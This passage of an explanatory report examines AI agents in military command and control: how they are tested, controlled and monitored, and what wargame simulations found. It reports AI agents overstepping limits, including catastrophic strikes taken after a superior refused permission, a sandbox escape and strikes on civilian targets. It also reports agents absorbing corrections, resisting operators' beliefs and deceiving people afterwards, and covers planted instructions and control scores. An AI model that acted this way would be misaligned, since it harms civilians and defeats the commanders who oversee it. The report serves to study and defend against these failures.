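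The 82 percent can also be too high. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), average step accuracy fell from 58 percent in the first third of long runs to 44 percent in the last third. A force that measured 99 percent step accuracy in short exercises could not assume the same accuracy at step 60 of a night-long operation.

An agent's chance of completing a long task depends heavily on whether it recovers from its errors. In a simple model by Wang and colleagues, a run without an error has a 3 percent chance of picking one up at each step, and a run with an error has a 5 percent chance of failing for good. If the agent cannot recover, about 10 percent of runs have not failed after 100 steps. If it has a 25 percent chance at each step of finding and fixing the error, the figure is about 60 percent. These rates are made up, but real agents do seem to recover poorly. In Rahman and colleagues' tests,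 agents solved the task in only 30.5 percent of the runs in which they made a mistake. When no error message appeared, they noticed their first mistake about one time in seven.

Software engineering agents recovered 72 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for computer-use agents. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since failing tests expose mistakes in code. Targeting is probably closer to computer use in this respect, because a target database accepts an entry for the wrong truck without reporting an error.

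### What established tests take for granted

Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO. They identified eight assumptions behind these practices and concluded that agents weaken all of them. An agent can pass a well-run test and still behave differently in the field, because the reasoning that leads from the test to the field no longer holds. They propose ten narrower claims that an armed force might still be able to support:

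| What testers assume | How an agent weakens it | Narrower claims |
|---|---|---|
| They can describe its behaviour, inputs and connections in advance (3 assumptions) | It invents plans, chooses its sources and may gain tools after the test | It is trusted only for a defined role; testers can recognise a bad plan behind a good answer; rules check serious actions before they happen (3 claims) |
| Repeated runs are comparable, results stay valid and the goal stays fixed (3) | Small differences grow, memory builds up and the agent reorders its goals | Testers can tell a real change from random variation, find its cause, and correct it in time (3) |
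| Parts that work alone will work together (1) | One agent's free text becomes another's input | Testers retest the whole team, observe its internal messages, trace failures to their source and detect new group behaviour (4) |
| A person can supervise it (1) | It adapts and delegates faster than the person can follow | None assessed |

The claims depend on mostly new methods that nobody has validated for command and control. Richard and colleagues worked from public documents and a dozen interviews, and ran no experiments. Classified programmes may have solved some of these problems.

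An agent can reach a correct answer through a bad plan, and this is hard to detect. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, three quarters of them irreversible, and some occurred in runs that passed their final test. An agent that finds the right launcher by obeying a planted instruction would also pass a test that checked only the coordinates. Testers could use another model to check the agent's log, but the best of six leading models found the first mistake in fewer than a third of the failed runs. A much smaller model that Rahman and colleagues trained for the job did better, which suggests that specialised checkers are worth building.

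#### A shared map at sea

In one of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, an agent maintains a map of everything around a group of warships. It chooses which radars, aircraft and underwater sensors to query based on where the map seems to have gaps. An evaluator might want to know whether heavy rain makes the map less accurate. But the agent may query different sources in the rain, so if a boat is missing from the map, the evaluator can't easily tell whether the weather or the agent's choice of sources caused the error.

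The agent also carries the map, including its own guesses, from one watch to the next. If a submarine dives at two o'clock and the agent infers that it turned north, the officer who takes over at six sees a submarine to the north and has no way to know that no sensor detected it there. The guess may also affect where the agent looks next. None of this triggers a new test, because nobody has changed the software.

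Labelling every entry with its source and time would let the officer separate sightings from guesses. The navy could also keep an unchanged copy of the agent that passed its tests and regularly run it on a sample of the live data. If the two versions began to disagree, testers would know that the working agent's memory had changed its behaviour.

#### A campaign plan in pieces

In another scenario, an agent drafts options for a campaign and delegates parts of the work to subagents for supplies, strikes and reconnaissance. Two staffs that give it the same problem can receive different plans even if neither made a mistake, so one good plan is weak evidence that the next will be good. Testers would have to run the same problem many times from the same starting memory and measure how much the plans differ.

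When people did this work, the supply officer and the strike planner might have discovered the tanker conflict by talking to each other. Here, the agent that merges the parts has to find such conflicts. Testers can check how well it does this by inserting a known error, such as a wrong take-off time, into one subagent's report and tracking how far it spreads. Testing the subagents separately would not be enough. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output 43 percent of the time by combining two models, but less than 3 percent of the time from either model alone.

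### Measuring control during a mission

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes that armed forces measure their control over agents continuously instead of treating it as something they either have or lack. The proposal covers six ways to lose control:

| Failure | What happens | Main proposed measure |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The agent understands an order differently from the operator | Test sample orders beforehand, some alongside false intelligence |
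| Correction absorption | The agent accepts a correction but barely changes course | Require at least 90% of the intended change for large corrections and 60% for moderate ones |
| Belief resistance | The agent trusts its own evidence over the operator's | Make it defer to the operator, and reset beliefs based on bad sources |
| Commitment irreversibility | Small permitted actions add up to something nobody can undo | Give each mission an "irreversibility budget" |
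| State divergence | The operator's idea of what the agent is doing goes out of date | Schedule check-ins, and allow only reversible actions after a missed one |
| Cascade severance | Agents treat a faulty member of the group as a threat and become harder to correct | Report the fault to a person and isolate unresponsive agents |

Each of the six failures has a score between 0 and 1, and the lowest becomes the Control Quality Score. Below 0.6, an agent may take only reversible actions. Below 0.2, it goes to a safe state, such as returning to base. Software outside the agent enforces these limits, so the agent can't avoid them by arguing for an exception.

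Sahoo's only demonstration is an invented mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing. After 23 minutes an enemy feeds them false sensor data, and the score falls from 0.92 to 0.64. The commander tells the drones to ignore the supposed target, but one shifts only 40 percent of its sensor time away from it. The score drops to 0.58 and the restrictions take effect. Resetting the drone's beliefs raises the score to 0.71, and it reaches 0.86 after a scheduled check-in 12 minutes later.

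The final rise in the overall score is not quite consistent with the scheme's own rules. After the reset, the lowest of the six scores is 0.71, for the remaining irreversibility budget. The overall score can't go above 0.71 unless somebody enlarges that budget, and nobody does in Sahoo's account of the mission.

A bigger difficulty is that there is no established way to calculate several of the scores, such as the distance between what an order meant and what the agent understood. Sahoo acknowledges that the measures still need calibration against real agents. An enemy could also push the score down so that the restrictions stop drones that were working properly.

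One part of the scheme has some support from a civilian simulation of a similar idea. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents, each limited to orders of $50,000, at a company willing to risk $250,000 in unrecoverable losses. When a price alert prompted every agent to buy, each order passed its own check, but together the orders exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. A single budget shared by all the agents kept every run within the limit, as long as the software priced each purchase correctly. Air defence could have the same problem. If 20 agents may each fire two interceptors and one false radar track reaches them all, they can fire 40 interceptors without any agent breaking its own rule.

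The simulation supports counting irreversible actions across a whole group. It doesn't test any military agent, nor does it test the Control Quality Score or the belief reset, which remain proposals.

### Why teams of agents check less

A commander can't count on agents in a team to catch each other's mistakes. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that agents often compound them instead. In one experiment, a single agent or a team of nine (a manager and eight programmers) built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between the two goals.

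With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than the single agent's software did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. But when the task was a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A military force could not predict how a team of agents would behave by testing one agent, or by testing the team on a different task.

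The agents in the sepsis teams mostly stuck to their own modules. They were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they found fewer of its failures, and they were less likely to fix the ones they found. These differences statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap. This explanation fitted the news recommender less well.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried many remedies. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help, even when the researchers told reviewers to look for safety problems. The best results came when the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing the work, and one agent was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any part of it. A similar arrangement helped teams that wrote consulting proposals.

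In these office tasks, as in the campaign-planning scenario, a coordinator hands out parts of the work and each agent sees mainly its own. The tasks also involve a trade-off between safety and another goal, as a strike does when waiting protects civilians but lets a launcher escape. However, the experiments had no enemy, no human staff and no events unfolding while the agents worked, and all the models were versions of Claude. The 59-point gap does not show how much a military team would lose, but the tendency to leave responsibility for the whole task to others could plausibly appear there too.

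In the launcher case, a safety lead would check the strike option against the no-strike list, the latest video and the other agents' assumptions, and could block it. A targeting specialist or lawyer may already do this job. An armed force that replaced them with several specialised agents would need to explicitly assign the job to someone.

### Limits that hold whatever the model does

A safety lead that is a model can be wrong or misled. Ordinary software enforces other protections, so they work regardless of what any model writes.

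The simplest safeguard is to withhold a tool. If an agent that searches for launchers has no command for sending fire orders, a planted instruction to fire has no direct effect, though the agent could still mislead the officer who reads its report. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that designers can reduce the harm from irreversible actions only by making them reversible or moving them to the end, and that a better model or prompt cannot reduce it once the agent has acted. The launcher agent, for example, could prepare everything else before anyone commits the rockets.

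Hard constraints check an agent's tool call before it runs. A rule that blocks every strike within 500 metres of a clinic would still apply if the agent's summaries dropped the commander's order to avoid the clinic. The rule must read the clinic's position from a record that the agent can't edit, or an error in the agent's memory could disable it. Constraints need precise terms, like the air defence rules that a commander approves in advance. Even a precise distance rule won't reveal that a target identified as a launcher is really a bread van.

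An agent's permissions can be set to expire. An agent might be allowed to redirect drones over one valley for two hours, after which an officer has to renew the permission. This limits how long an outdated order or a successful attack on the agent can do damage, but the permission may run out in the middle of a useful task. A shared budget could also cap the total number of rockets the agents can commit. In Mohammadi's simulation, the shared budget let through only 14 percent of the purchases prompted by the price alert.

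Staged fielding gives an agent more powers gradually. At first the agent could write proposals that nobody acts on, while staff do the work themselves and compare the results. If it does well, it might start requesting drones, and later drafting strike options against a few types of target. Testers should also try to break through the barriers that contain the agent, since OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated environment in July.

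Richard and colleagues recommend treating the decision to field an agent as ongoing, setting conditions under which old test results expire, and naming an owner for the remaining risk. They also want a new assessment whenever a team of agents changes its members or structure. A new model should count as such a change, and the agent should then return to the stage where it writes proposals but nobody acts on them. A headquarters that adopted every frontier model within 30 days of its release, as the Pentagon's strategy requires, could spend much of its time at that stage.

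## What simulations of models deciding alone have found

Hard limits in ordinary software apply no matter what a model decides. To study what models decide without such limits, researchers have run simulations in which no human approves the model's decisions. In some of these studies, an attack changes the simulated world and the other side responds. In others, the model only recommends an action, and the test ends once it answers.

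### Escalation between simulated nations

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for much of the later work. One language model played eight invented nations at once over fourteen turns, each representing a day. Every turn, each nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The actions took effect without human approval. Fixed rules adjusted figures such as each nation's military capacity, and another language model described the consequences before the next turn. The researchers tested five models in three opening situations (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 150 simulations.

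The researchers measured aggression with an escalation score. A nation lost 2 points for each de-escalating action and gained 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear attack. All five models escalated early on. GPT-3.5's score rose the most, from about 10 points to 26 in the neutral situation. Some scores jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted these jumps. All the models also built up their armed forces, although they could have disarmed.

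The evidence for lasting escalation is weaker. Average escalation scores were higher at the end than at the start for every model in every situation, but most of the increases were small enough that they could have been due to chance.

Nuclear attacks were rare except with GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. About 7 percent of its actions were nuclear attacks, and its output once justified one with the words "We have it! Let's use it." In the neutral situation, nuclear attacks made up about 0.2 percent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none.

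The escalation score is a poor guide to which model is most dangerous, because it adds up points for actions, and many minor actions can outscore a few severe ones. Three acts of posturing, for example, earn as many points as one act of serious non-violent escalation. In the neutral situation, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 points without taking any violent action, while Llama-2-Chat averaged 4.4 and sometimes used nuclear weapons. GPT-4 took about three times as many actions as Llama-2-Chat, counting messages.

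The set-up also encouraged conflict, because even in the neutral situation some nations wanted to overturn the existing order and others wanted to keep it. Rivera and colleagues present the results as a proof of concept and warn that different prompts could have made the models more or less aggressive.

### Acting without permission and striking civilians

*Nuclear Deployed* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a single agent would take a catastrophic step, such as a nuclear strike, when given the ability to do so in a simulation where its action took effect. An average score for eight nations does not show this. The study ran 14,400 simulations with 12 models. Only 4,800 tested whether the agent would take the catastrophic action, half of them set in a war and half in a laboratory. The other 9,600 tested whether an agent would deceive people afterwards.

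Agents took the catastrophic action in 13 to 99 percent of runs, depending on the model and the scenario. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused in the war scenario. The researchers designed the scenarios so that being helpful conflicted with avoiding harm. The percentages are therefore evidence of what models can do under that pressure, not estimates of how often they would do it in ordinary use.

Xu and colleagues also tested agents that needed permission, and found that some took the catastrophic action anyway, even after a superior had refused. This was rare for GPT-4o, which broke the rule in 0 to 8 of every 1,000 runs. Without a permission rule, the lowest rate of catastrophic action for any model was 130 per 1,000, so the rule seems to have worked nearly every time for GPT-4o.

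Most targeting decisions concern attacks much smaller than a nuclear strike. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) adapted the multi-nation design to study which targets models choose. In each simulation, one model played six nations in an air conflict, again for fourteen turns and with no human approval. Each nation could take three actions a turn from a list of 30. Half of the listed actions were strikes, five on military targets, five on civilian targets, and five on targets that serve both civilians and armed forces, such as bridges and power stations. Drinkall ran 90 simulations, 30 for each of three models.

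| Measure | Gemini 2.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one strike on a civilian target | 16.7% | About a third | 66.7% |
| Civilian strikes per run | 0.90 | 1.50 | 3.47 |
| Strikes on dual-use targets per run | 14.77 | 16.83 | 17.43 |
| Average harm per strike, turns 1–4 | 12.5 | 13.4 | 24.9 |
| Average harm per strike, turns 10–14 | 23.3 | 22.0 | 37.4 |

The percentages in the first row cover the actions of all six nations over fourteen turns. If the nations had acted independently, each nation's chance of striking a civilian target during a run would have been about 3 percent for Gemini 2.5 and 17 percent for Llama 3.1. A run allowed up to 252 actions, and a program choosing them at random would have struck civilian targets about 42 times, so even Llama 3.1 mostly avoided them. The law of war still forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, however rarely they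 happen.

Drinkall measured harm by giving each kind of civilian or dual-use target a fixed number of expected civilian deaths, averaged from three real attacks in the past ten years. A bridge counts as 5, a railway station as 30, a refugee camp as 86 and a hospital as 210. The harm figure is the average of these values across only the civilian and dual-use strikes a model chose. For all three models together, it rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

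Drinkall interprets this as growing tolerance for civilian harm. However, a few severe strikes can raise the average sharply. Ten attacks on bridges average 5 deaths each, and adding a single attack on a hospital raises the average for all eleven to nearly 24. The average can also rise while total deaths fall, because it measures harm per strike. Drinkall also found that civilian strikes became more frequent in later turns, which supports the interpretation.

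Drinkall also acknowledges that the models may have attacked more often because half of their options were strikes. No people played the same game, so it is unclear whether human commanders would have kept to military targets or become less careful as the war went on.

### Nuclear crises with and without a deadline

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, gave models more room to plan and bluff. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led opposing nuclear superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both leaders' choices took effect at the same time.

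In more than 600 choices, no model took any of the eight conciliatory options, even the one that offered only a minimal concession. Models sometimes reduced their violence, but the mildest action any of them chose was to return to the starting position, which happened 45 times. In 95 percent of games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. Nuclear threats and attacks made the opponent de-escalate only about a quarter of the time.

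Some of this stubbornness probably came from the game. Every game had a winner, so a leader who gave up territory moved closer to defeat. In some scenarios, leaders also received instructions to press their advantage and a warning that the opportunity might not come again. A person who received those instructions in a board game might not offer concessions either.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Without one, it lost to both rivals every time, and its most aggressive action in the median game was nuclear posturing. With one, it won 75 percent of the time, and the median rose to just below all-out nuclear war. Opponents who had learned to expect restraint were unprepared. Claude won all its games against rivals when there was no deadline, but only a third when there was one.

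Payne did not run the same crisis with and without a deadline, so the results are weaker evidence than they appear that time pressure makes a restrained model dangerous. Some of the scenarios with deadlines also involved fear of a surprise attack or the survival of the regime, and either could have made GPT-5.2 more aggressive. In scenarios without a deadline, GPT-5.2 won no games against rivals, but it played only four, so that record is weak evidence.

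All-out nuclear war, the highest level of escalation, depended partly on a rule about accidents. Each turn, there was a small chance that the simulation would replace a leader's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that leader would know it was an accident. Leaders reached all-out nuclear war three times, always in games with a deadline between GPT-5.2 and Gemini. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of the accident rule, although several footnotes in the paper list these as its own choices.

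The rule does not make GPT-5.2 look cautious. In one case it had chosen a final nuclear warning, and in the other it had already chosen a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". A commander who read only that description might have thought the plan was restrained.

### Why the same model can look cautious or reckless

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) reported much calmer answers. Eight models acted as advisers and answered multiple-choice questions. Each exchange ended with the answer, which had no effect on any simulated world. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, and varying the country and wording produced 9,514 questions. Each model answered every question five times, for about 380,000 answers.

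In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Models recommended nuclear threats more often, in 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model.

The models' answers also varied when a question was repeated. They gave the same recommendation in all five attempts at an escalation question only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some attempts and a non-nuclear option in others. An officer who asked only once would have no way to notice this. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

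The country a model advised affected its recommendations more than the wording did. On average, models recommended a nuclear threat or attack in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and about 10 percent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that this difference may not be bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek V3.2 and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7. It did not raise the rate significantly for the other five models.

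The main test made models choose from a fixed list of answers, so they could not combine options or attach conditions to one, as real advisers routinely do. When the researchers repeated a sample of questions with "none of the above" as an extra option, models chose it for 19 percent of the escalation questions, usually to propose one of these kinds of answers.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, published the same month, Touchent (2026) found that the language of a question can change the decision. Nine models advised a fictional country, Alpha, on the last move of a game about a scarce resource. Touchent had fixed the nine earlier rounds, so each run produced one recommendation, on a scale from 0 (pass) to 10 (nuclear launch). Alpha's enemy had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. Touchent told the models that their leaders expected them to win, and did not mention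 civilians or ethics. Touchent asked in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, with Alpha losing, level or far ahead, and ran each combination 30 times per model, for a total of 3,240 runs.

When Alpha was far ahead and had no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 percent of English runs and no Japanese ones. When the sides were level, the figures were 93 and 17 percent. When Alpha was losing and could win only by launching, they were 97 and 90 percent, so the language made little difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro also recommended launching less often in Japanese when Alpha was ahead. Five other models recommended a launch in most runs in every language.

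In a further test, Touchent told Claude Sonnet 4.6 which language to reason in:

| Language of the question | Language of the reasoning | Launch recommended |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 93% |
| English | Japanese | 37% |
| Japanese | English | 80% |
| Japanese | Japanese | 7% |

The language of the reasoning mattered most. The first two rows used the same English question, so a faulty translation can't explain the drop from 93 to 37 percent. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on their victims, and that models pick this up in training. The model used moral terms more often in Japanese, but nobody outside the companies can inspect the training data to check the explanation.

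Using Japanese does not reliably make models safer, and other languages sometimes made them more aggressive. When the sides were evenly matched, Claude Opus 4.6 never recommended a launch in English but did in 30 percent of runs in Portuguese. An instruction that seems harmless can have just as large an effect. Telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason in English, when the question was already in English, raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 percent.

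GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, with very different results:

| Study | GPT-5.2's role | How often it chose to use nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser answering one question about a crisis | In under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Leader of a superpower for a whole game | In 64% of games |
| Touchent | Adviser on the last move against a defenceless enemy | In 93–100% of runs, depending on the language and situation |

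Part of the difference between the first two results comes from their units. Games in Payne's tournament lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with an independent 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 28 percent of games that long. The rest of the difference must come from the situations, the instructions and the options. A headline figure for the share of simulations in which a model uses nuclear weapons describes that model in that game, and another game can produce nearly the opposite result.

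### What a human baseline adds

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave one of these games to people as well as models to check whether people would behave better. They recruited 214 people with experience in government, the armed forces, intelligence or academic research, and divided them into 48 teams. The teams advised the US president during a confrontation between an American aircraft carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. Whatever a team advised, the weapon then misfired and killed Chinese crew members, and the team had to plan a response.

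GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game 80 times each. In each game, one model wrote the discussion of a six-person team and then stated the team's choices. There were 21 possible actions over the two moves, none of them nuclear. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of these actions about as often as the experts did. The number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With only 48 human teams, the study could easily have missed small differences, so similar rates do not mean that the models and the experts thought alike.

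After a de-escalatory first move, GPT-4 made an aggressive second move 73 percent of the time. Teams of human experts did so 65 percent of the time, and the margins of error overlap. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were further from the experts, at 85 and 86 percent. Payne's summary that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts is too strong, because the differences depended on the model and the action.

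The comparison revealed other differences that an escalation score would have missed:

- Experts argued with each other. The simulated team members made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the researchers told them to.
- Describing every member of a simulated team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to its choices.
- When the briefing included the president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, protect the ships and avoid escalation, GPT-3.5 recommended firing on the Chinese boats more often.

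The experts are an imperfect standard because they were playing a game with no lives at stake and the sample leaned towards an American view of the world. Still, no other study here has even this much to compare its models with. Rivera and colleagues suspected that their models de-escalated less than people do in similar wargames, but no people had played the same game. It would be useful to give human teams Payne's 30 options and the same instructions. If they never conceded anything either, the models' refusal to compromise would be better evidence about the game than about AI.

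### Which of the tested models are outdated

The oldest results come from models that are now several generations behind. All the figures in Rivera and colleagues' study come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2, and those in the comparison with experts come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 models in the 2025 studies are also outdated. The three studies from 2026 used newer models, including GPT-5.2, several versions of Claude 4 and Gemini 3, and DeepSeek V3.2. By December the leading developers had released more capable models than any of these.

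Newer models did not consistently act more safely or more like people. GPT-4 was less violent than GPT-3.5 in the simulation with eight nations, but it acted less like the experts in the game about Taiwan, and GPT-4o acted even less like them. Xu and colleagues found that better reasoning often made agents more likely to take catastrophic actions. Readers therefore can't tell from a study's age whether its figures are too high or too low for later models.

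## Which simulation findings apply to which systems

A simulation result comes from one game, with its own instructions, rules and list of actions. It is a guide to a military system only if the game resembles the system's work. Richard and colleagues apply the same principle to all military testing. Test evidence supports a claim about a fielded system only as far as the tested version, the conditions, the sampled cases and the measures match real use. For simulations of language models, this comes down to five conditions:

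1. The output takes effect without a person choosing. In the games, an attack happens as soon as the model names it.
2. The available actions are alike. A model's choice between a trade deal and an invasion reveals little about how it would choose between a rocket battery and an aircraft.
3. The model sees similar information.
4. Decisions repeat with feedback, so that the result of one choice becomes part of the material for the next.
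5. The model is of the same kind, with similar instructions, documents and tools. Jensen and colleagues warn that a model may behave differently once an organisation has configured it, and that each configured system needs its own tests.

Whether a person chooses the action affects how many of the model's bad proposals are carried out, while the other conditions affect how often the model makes them. A study can therefore be a good guide to what an agent will propose even if an officer must approve every strike.

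### How the four kinds of system compare

| Condition | Targeting | Air defence | Drone fleets | Cyber response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No person chooses | For searches, not strikes | In automatic mode | Often, after launch | Planned for some tasks |
| Similar actions | Yes, in one study of strikes | No | Partly | Rarely |
| Similar information | Partly | No | Little | Little |
| Repeated decisions with feedback | Yes, over days | Yes, but only for minutes | Yes, during a mission | Yes, during an intrusion |
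| Similar model | Partly | No public evidence of one | Probably, for reading orders | Partly |

**Targeting.** The Pentagon says Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously, so a person should choose each strike, but nobody has to approve every database search. The models in Drinkall's simulations chose among airbases, bridges and power stations, which also appear on real target lists. Those models and a targeting agent both take written reports as input, but the agent's reports may conflict, while Drinkall's game left out uncertain information. Damage reports from one strike feed into the next decision. The Pentagon buys general-purpose models from some of the companies whose models researchers have tested, then adds its own data and tools.

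**Air defence.** The simulations are a poor guide to air defence unless a force lets a language model decide which aircraft are threatening. Some air defence systems can fire without a person choosing each shot, but they match interceptors to radar tracks, which has no counterpart in the games, and they work from measurements such as speed and height. They get feedback within seconds, but a raid is usually over too soon for the gradual changes that researchers saw over fourteen turns. Davidovic knew of no public evidence that a language-model agent is central to Lattice.

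**Drone fleets.** After an operator approves a mission, the drones may act for hours without another human decision. They can move, follow or attack, so they share some actions with the simulated air forces, but they can't conduct diplomacy. The drones mostly receive video and position data, while the language model works mainly from the commander's order. If the software replans during the flight, it also gets feedback. OpenAI and xAI took part in the Pentagon's contest, so the models that read orders are probably related to those in the studies, though a drone could carry only a small model.

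**Cyber response.** For now a person is in the loop for all of Army Cyber Command's agents, but the command plans to let them do some tasks unsupervised. Blocking an address or isolating a laptop is unlike anything in the games, though attacking foreign networks would be a closer match. Cyber agents read logs and alerts rather than accounts of a crisis, and an intruder's reactions give them feedback within minutes. The agents may run on general-purpose models, but their instructions are much narrower.

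### How many mistakes get past the reviewers

A simple formula connects a model that acts alone to one with human reviewers:

wrong actions executed = proposals × share wrong × share of errors that reviewers miss

In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 1,000 proposals, and 20 of them are wrong. Without review, all 20 would lead to wrong actions. Reviewers who catch 90 percent of the wrong proposals would let 2 through, while reviewers who catch 20 percent would let 16 through.

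The share of errors that reviewers miss therefore roughly indicates how closely a supervised system resembles a simulation without supervision. The resemblance is slight if reviewers miss 10 percent of errors and close if they miss 80 percent.

Speed can increase both the number of proposals an agent makes and the share of errors that reviewers miss, because they have less time to check each proposal.

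The formula leaves out good proposals that reviewers reject. It also treats each proposal as separate, but an error that nobody catches may stay in the agent's records and lead to others. Poor review can therefore raise the share of later proposals that are wrong.

#### When many proposals share one mistake

If the 20 wrong proposals have unrelated causes, reviewers who catch 90 percent of errors will nearly always let through five or fewer. But suppose all 20 have the same cause, such as an image classifier that labels a common make of refrigerated lorry as a missile launcher. A reviewer who recognises the lorry rejects all 20, and one who doesn't approves them all. If nine reviewers in ten recognise it, and one is on duty each day, the average is still two wrong strikes a day, but they come 20 at a time, on one day in ten. After a week without a mistake, headquarters might conclude that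 its review works well.

A second language model might not catch such shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. This figure covers only questions both models got wrong, so it is not the share of errors a checker would miss. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies. A model that graded the others also accepted wrong answers that matched its own, so it overrated weaker models.

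*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their errors on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that such agreement may partly reflect the questions, since most models get hard ones wrong. This matters much less to a commander than to someone studying why models agree, because a second model that fails on the same hard targets as the first is a poor check on it either way.

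### What may carry over to targeting agents

**Unstable answers** are the most likely to carry over, because they don't depend on a nuclear crisis or a simulated government. In the launcher case, an agent might put the rocket battery first on one run and continued surveillance first on the next, and the officer would see only one of these lists. Jensen and colleagues found that models often changed their recommendations about escalation when a question was repeated. However, they used a temperature of 1, which allows a fair amount of randomness in a model's choice of words. A headquarters could lower the temperature so that identical requests got the same answer more often, but requests in a war are rarely identical, and small changes of wording can also change an answer.

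Consistency also varies by subject. The same models gave the same answer all five times to 99 percent of questions about whether a state should seek nuclear weapons, compared with 43 percent of questions about escalation. Consistency on targeting could be close to either figure. An armed force could measure it by running several hundred old target files through the software five times each and counting how often the top choice changes.

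**The choice of civilian targets** carries over less directly to real targeting systems. Drinkall's models could select an action labelled as a strike on a hospital. Real targeting software would probably check a no-strike list first, and its agent would be more likely to mistake a hospital for a barracks. The game did not test for that error because all its labels were correct.

Drinkall's results on dual-use targets are more relevant. Attacks on these targets can be lawful, so a no-strike list may not block them, and somebody has to weigh the military gain against the harm to civilians. All three models often chose such targets. Those strikes may have been justified, but they are the kind of attack that most needs a person's judgement.

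**Harm that rises over time** could also occur in real systems if an agent uses past approvals as a guide. Suppose an officer approves a strike that will probably kill five civilians because the target is exceptionally important. The agent's record might include the number of deaths but not the reason they were accepted. A week later, the agent could treat five deaths as normal for an ordinary target. But part of the rise in the game may have come from its design, since one model played all six nations and each reacted to the others' attacks. A real agent would face a separate enemy, and its commander could restate the limits every morning.

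A fixed limit on expected deaths would stop only some of this drift. Drinkall cites a report that in Afghanistan in 2008, urban strikes with an expected toll of 35 civilians needed approval from as high as the defence secretary. In the simulation, the expected toll was above 35 for every civilian target and 30 or less for every dual-use target. Under the 2008 rule, a senior official would have had to approve every strike on a civilian target, but none of the far more numerous dual-use strikes. An agent that moved from bridges (5 expected deaths) to railway stations (30) would make its average strike six times as deadly without reaching the limit. Staff would also need to monitor the average and total expected deaths.

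### Why nuclear escalation carries over least

A targeting agent that proposes strikes on launchers has little in common with the superpower leaders in Payne's games. Payne also gave the leaders personalities, including one with a high tolerance for risk, and a military developer would have little reason to give an agent a personality. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

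Tactical software does not choose among national strategies, so its defenders are right that most comparisons with simulated heads of state don't apply to it. The comparisons are more relevant to software that helps senior staff plan a campaign, which might suggest a nuclear threat as one option. Jensen and colleagues found that models recommended nuclear threats far more often than nuclear use. A president would still decide, but the list of options could influence the decision.

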